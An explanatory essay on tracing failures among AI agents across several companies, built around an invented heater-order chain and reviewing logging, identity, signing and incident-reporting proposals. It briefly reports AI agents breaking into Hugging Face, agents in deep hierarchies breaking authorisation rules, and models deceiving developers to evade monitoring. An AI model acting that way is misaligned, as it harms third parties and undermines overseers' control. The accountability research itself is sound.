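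In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated the break-in in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

None of these failures passed through a chain of agents belonging to several companies. This is weak evidence that such failures don't happen, because public databases mostly record harms that have become public, and companies have little reason to publicise failures they find and fix internally.

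### A broken attribution chain

Reid and colleagues call a failure between organisations' agents a "broken attribution chain" when nobody can join the records needed to reconstruct it. An invented order for heaters shows how this could happen. The purchasing agent at Hazel, a hotel company, buys through Larch, a buying service. Larch's agent orders from Maple, a wholesaler. Maple's agent orders from Oak, an importer, and Oak's agent buys the transport.

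On Monday Hazel's agent asks for 50 heaters at $200 each. It gives a spending limit of $10,000 and a deadline of Friday, meaning the heaters must be in the hotel by then. On Tuesday a manager at Hazel decides that 30 heaters are enough and cuts the limit to $6,000. Larch's agent read the limit on Monday and does not check it again. On Wednesday it orders 50 heaters from Maple with "deadline: Friday". Maple's agent takes a deadline to be the day goods leave the warehouse, so it tells Oak's agent to dispatch by Friday. Oak's agent books a lorry for Friday afternoon. The 50 heaters reach the hotel the following Monday, after the guests who needed them have gone home, and Hazel refuses to pay.

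| Company | What its log contains | What its log leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hazel | Monday's request and Tuesday's cut in the limit | Whether Larch's agent knew about the cut |
| Larch | Monday's limit and Wednesday's order to Maple | The limit in force on Wednesday, and what Maple took "deadline" to mean |
| Maple | An order with "deadline: Friday", and its own order to "dispatch by Friday" | What Hazel meant by the deadline |
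| Oak | An order to dispatch by Friday, and a lorry booked for Friday | Who needed the heaters, and when |

The main question in the dispute is whether the order that Oak filled matched what Hazel still wanted when Larch placed it, and no single log contains the answer. An investigator needs Hazel's log to find Wednesday's limit, Larch's to find the limit its agent relied on, and Maple's to find where "deadline" became "dispatch by". The investigator also has to match entries across the logs, even though each company uses its own order numbers. If Maple combined Larch's order with two others, Oak's log may show one order for 180 heaters and none for 50.

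Reid and colleagues describe both faults in this example. Companies using structured order forms can still misunderstand each other if they interpret the same field differently. An agent can keep relying on an outdated permission because it checks the permission only once, at the start of a negotiation that lasts for days. Longer chains of delegation may make such problems worse. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents in some hierarchies broke authorisation rules more often as tasks passed through more levels, even when they completed more of the work.

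Some of the proposed remedies would prevent the dispute. Hazel and its suppliers could agree on what a deadline is, and Larch's agent could check the limit again just before committing. A cooling-off period would give Hazel's manager time to cancel. The remedies below mainly concern what an investigator could establish afterwards.

### What each remedy would establish

Verifiable identity would link every agent to an owner that other companies can check. It could prove that Larch owned the agent that ordered from Maple. Each running copy needs its own identifier, because Larch may have thirty identical copies at work. But an identity does not show that an agent still had permission to spend $10,000. For that, Hazel needs a way to withdraw a permission and tell everyone who might rely on it, which is hard without a central authority. Current decentralised systems issue credentials that soon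 expire, and Reid and colleagues think this works poorly for long-running agents. Agents also lack a widely trusted issuer like Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates that browsers can check.

A shared tamper-evident log would let the companies detect later changes to a record. Each entry commonly includes a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if the data changes. If Maple later changes "dispatch" to "deliver", that entry's hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry. Maple could recalculate every later hash, but the latest hash would then differ from any copy another company had kept.

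This protects only what somebody wrote down. It also preserves the order in which entries reached the log, which may differ from the order of the events. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that even a ledger that no single company controls does not solve the problem of matching entries. To match them, all four companies would have to attach the same reference to the heater order, and Maple would have to keep that reference when it combined orders.

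Records signed by each participant carry a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check. A signature shows that a company stands by a record, but the record may still be false. Maple could validly sign a false statement that Larch had asked for dispatch by Friday. If Larch had signed a record with "deadline: Friday", the contradiction would at least show where to look. It would be better for both companies to sign the same message at the time, since neither could then deny the wording, although they could still have understood it differently.

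*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) combines identity checks with signed logs. The company receiving a request checks who sent it and what the sender may do, then records each permitted action in its own log. Each entry lists the agent, model, time and tool, along with a hash of the details passed to the tool. Nobody can deny a logged action unless someone has stolen the signing key.

The hash keeps the details private, but those details are the main evidence in the heater dispute. An investigator could use the hash to check a copy of the order if somebody had kept one. A hash may also fail to hide a value that has only a few possibilities. Anyone who suspects that the value is a day of the week can hash all seven days and compare the results with the recorded hash, unless the company added a secret random value before hashing.

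An older system called PeerReview offers stronger guarantees. As *AUDITA* (2026) describes it, computers sign all their messages and witnesses audit the logs. The witnesses can tie any fault they detect to a faulty computer, and a computer that behaved correctly can always defend itself against a false accusation. But PeerReview defines a fault as a departure from the protocol, and no protocol defined "deadline" for the four purchasing agents. *AUDITA* proposes extending the protection against false accusation to cover degrees of responsibility for errors of meaning. Such responsibility is much harder to judge, as the experts who labelled failed agents' logs found.

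Origin tagging, also called taint tracing, marks each piece of data or each instruction with its source and carries the mark through every later step. Reid and colleagues propose it for finding where a malicious instruction entered a system. In the heater order, the tag "limit set by Hazel on Monday" would show that Larch's agent had used Monday's figure, but not whether that figure was still valid on Wednesday. Tags also become less useful when language models rewrite data. If an agent reads ten documents and writes one sentence, software that must not miss a source has to tag the sentence with all ten. After a few such steps, almost every piece of data carries almost every tag.

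Joint testing would put all the companies' agents in a shared trial environment. A hundred trial orders would probably reveal the confusion over deadlines. The trials would show how the agents tend to behave, but not what the agents did on a particular Wednesday. Pan and colleagues warn that test evidence may no longer be valid once a company changes a model, prompt or tool. A company without access to a joint test can build imitations of its partners' agents, but Hazel would probably put its own idea of a deadline into its imitation of Maple's agent and so miss the confusion.

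Oak would learn from shared incident reports that its punctual dispatch had caused a late delivery. Without them, it might never know that anything had gone wrong. If several of Maple's customers reported late goods, their reports could also point to Maple's use of the word as a possible cause. But each report is one company's account of events, and reports alone can't show how common a failure is, since twelve late deliveries would be alarming in 50 orders but not in 50,000. Pan and colleagues therefore use such accounts to classify causes but not to calculate rates.

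### Other proposals and legal duties

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from what an investigator needs to explain an incident. It divides causes into system factors, such as training and software design; contextual factors, such as the task and the available tools; and cognitive errors. A cognitive error is a visible failure to notice, understand, decide or act properly, and the term does not imply a human-like mind. In the heater order, Larch's software checked the limit only once (a system factor), the order contained an undefined term (a contextual factor), and Maple's agent misunderstood that term (a cognitive error). This classification is a good way to stop an inquiry from ending at the agent's mistake, though it does not settle which company's factor matters most.

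Ezell and colleagues also propose that an incident report include the agent's exact version, basic information about its tools, and logs with sensitive parts removed. The company would keep the full prompts, reasoning and tool responses for investigators, along with a history of changes to the system. This record is much fuller than the one *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* specifies, and it would let an investigator see how Maple's agent had interpreted the deadline. The agent's written reasoning would still be imperfect evidence, because it does not always reflect how the model reached its decision.

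Tracing a failure also depends on how long companies keep records. Anthropic's default in 2025 was 30 days, and a dispute over a bill can easily start later than that. Under some business customers' agreements, the developer stores no data by default. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when agents make purchases or other risky decisions.

Someone also has to keep the different companies' records consistent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this job to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. A marketplace could do this, but in the heater order each company hires the next, and nobody operates such a layer.

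Legal duties to report AI incidents focus on serious harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Companies subject to the duty must report an infrastructure disruption of this kind within two days, a death within ten, and other serious incidents within fifteen. The definition excludes near misses, and would also exclude a case like the late heaters.

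The European Commission's reporting template includes questions about which product was involved and what went wrong with "the system", and the definitive root cause goes in a final report. A framework from the OECD, an international economic organisation, includes a question about whether several interacting systems were involved. Sidhu and colleagues treat it as an open question how reports should describe each system's contribution. After a serious failure along a chain of four companies' products, each company could file a correct report on its own product without anyone explaining how the failures were connected.

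California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition of these incidents includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, even if nobody has been harmed. New York has adopted the same definition. These laws focus on model developers, so they would do little to make Larch or Maple keep better records.

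Technical standards may help with record-keeping. *AUDITA* mentions a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, for chained audit records that match the AI Act's logging requirements. But each log in the draft has a single writer, and the format does not trace where information came from. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log their agents' misbehaviour and investigate the most serious cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such investigations could explain why one company's agents misbehaved, but they would not connect the records of companies that only use agents.

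### Cost, secrecy and the incentive to stay out

The cost of tracing failures depends on how much the companies record. An entry with only the fields in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* takes a few hundred bytes, so a million actions would fit in less than a gigabyte. Full traces are much larger because they include every document an agent read. Checking agents as they work costs more still. Xing and Lin (2025) note in *Looking Forward* that reliability measures use extra computing power, energy and equipment, and suggest increasing them when the risk is high. A shared log can also cost several times the original estimate, as happened with the Consolidated Audit Trail, which American exchanges and brokers are still arguing over.

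Privacy is a stronger objection to full logs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a complete log as a high-value target for attackers, since it may contain the whole task, the agent's reasoning and personal data. Removing names doesn't reliably protect people, because attackers can sometimes work out who the data describe. Full logs can also expose trade secrets. For example, Maple's log shows what it pays Oak, which Larch would want to know.

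A reasonable compromise is for each company to keep its full records and share only the time, a hash and a common reference. After a failure, it would give an investigator the relevant records. It could still refuse or say it had lost them, but the hash would reveal any changes to them. Reid and colleagues also describe cryptographic methods for proving a claim without revealing the details, such as showing that a buyer has enough money without disclosing its bank balance.

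Incompatible standards would limit such a scheme. If Hazel and Maple buy their agents from different suppliers, neither company's system may be able to check the other's credentials. No institution is clearly responsible for connecting such systems.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies may have little reason to join, especially if they expect blame. Even if 80% of companies keep compatible records, and each chooses independently, a chain of four companies will have complete records only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

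A marketplace can solve much of the tracing problem by making compatible records a condition of entry. Where nobody can require this, a careful company can still refuse to deal with agents whose owners it can't identify, though it would lose some business, possibly to less careful rivals.
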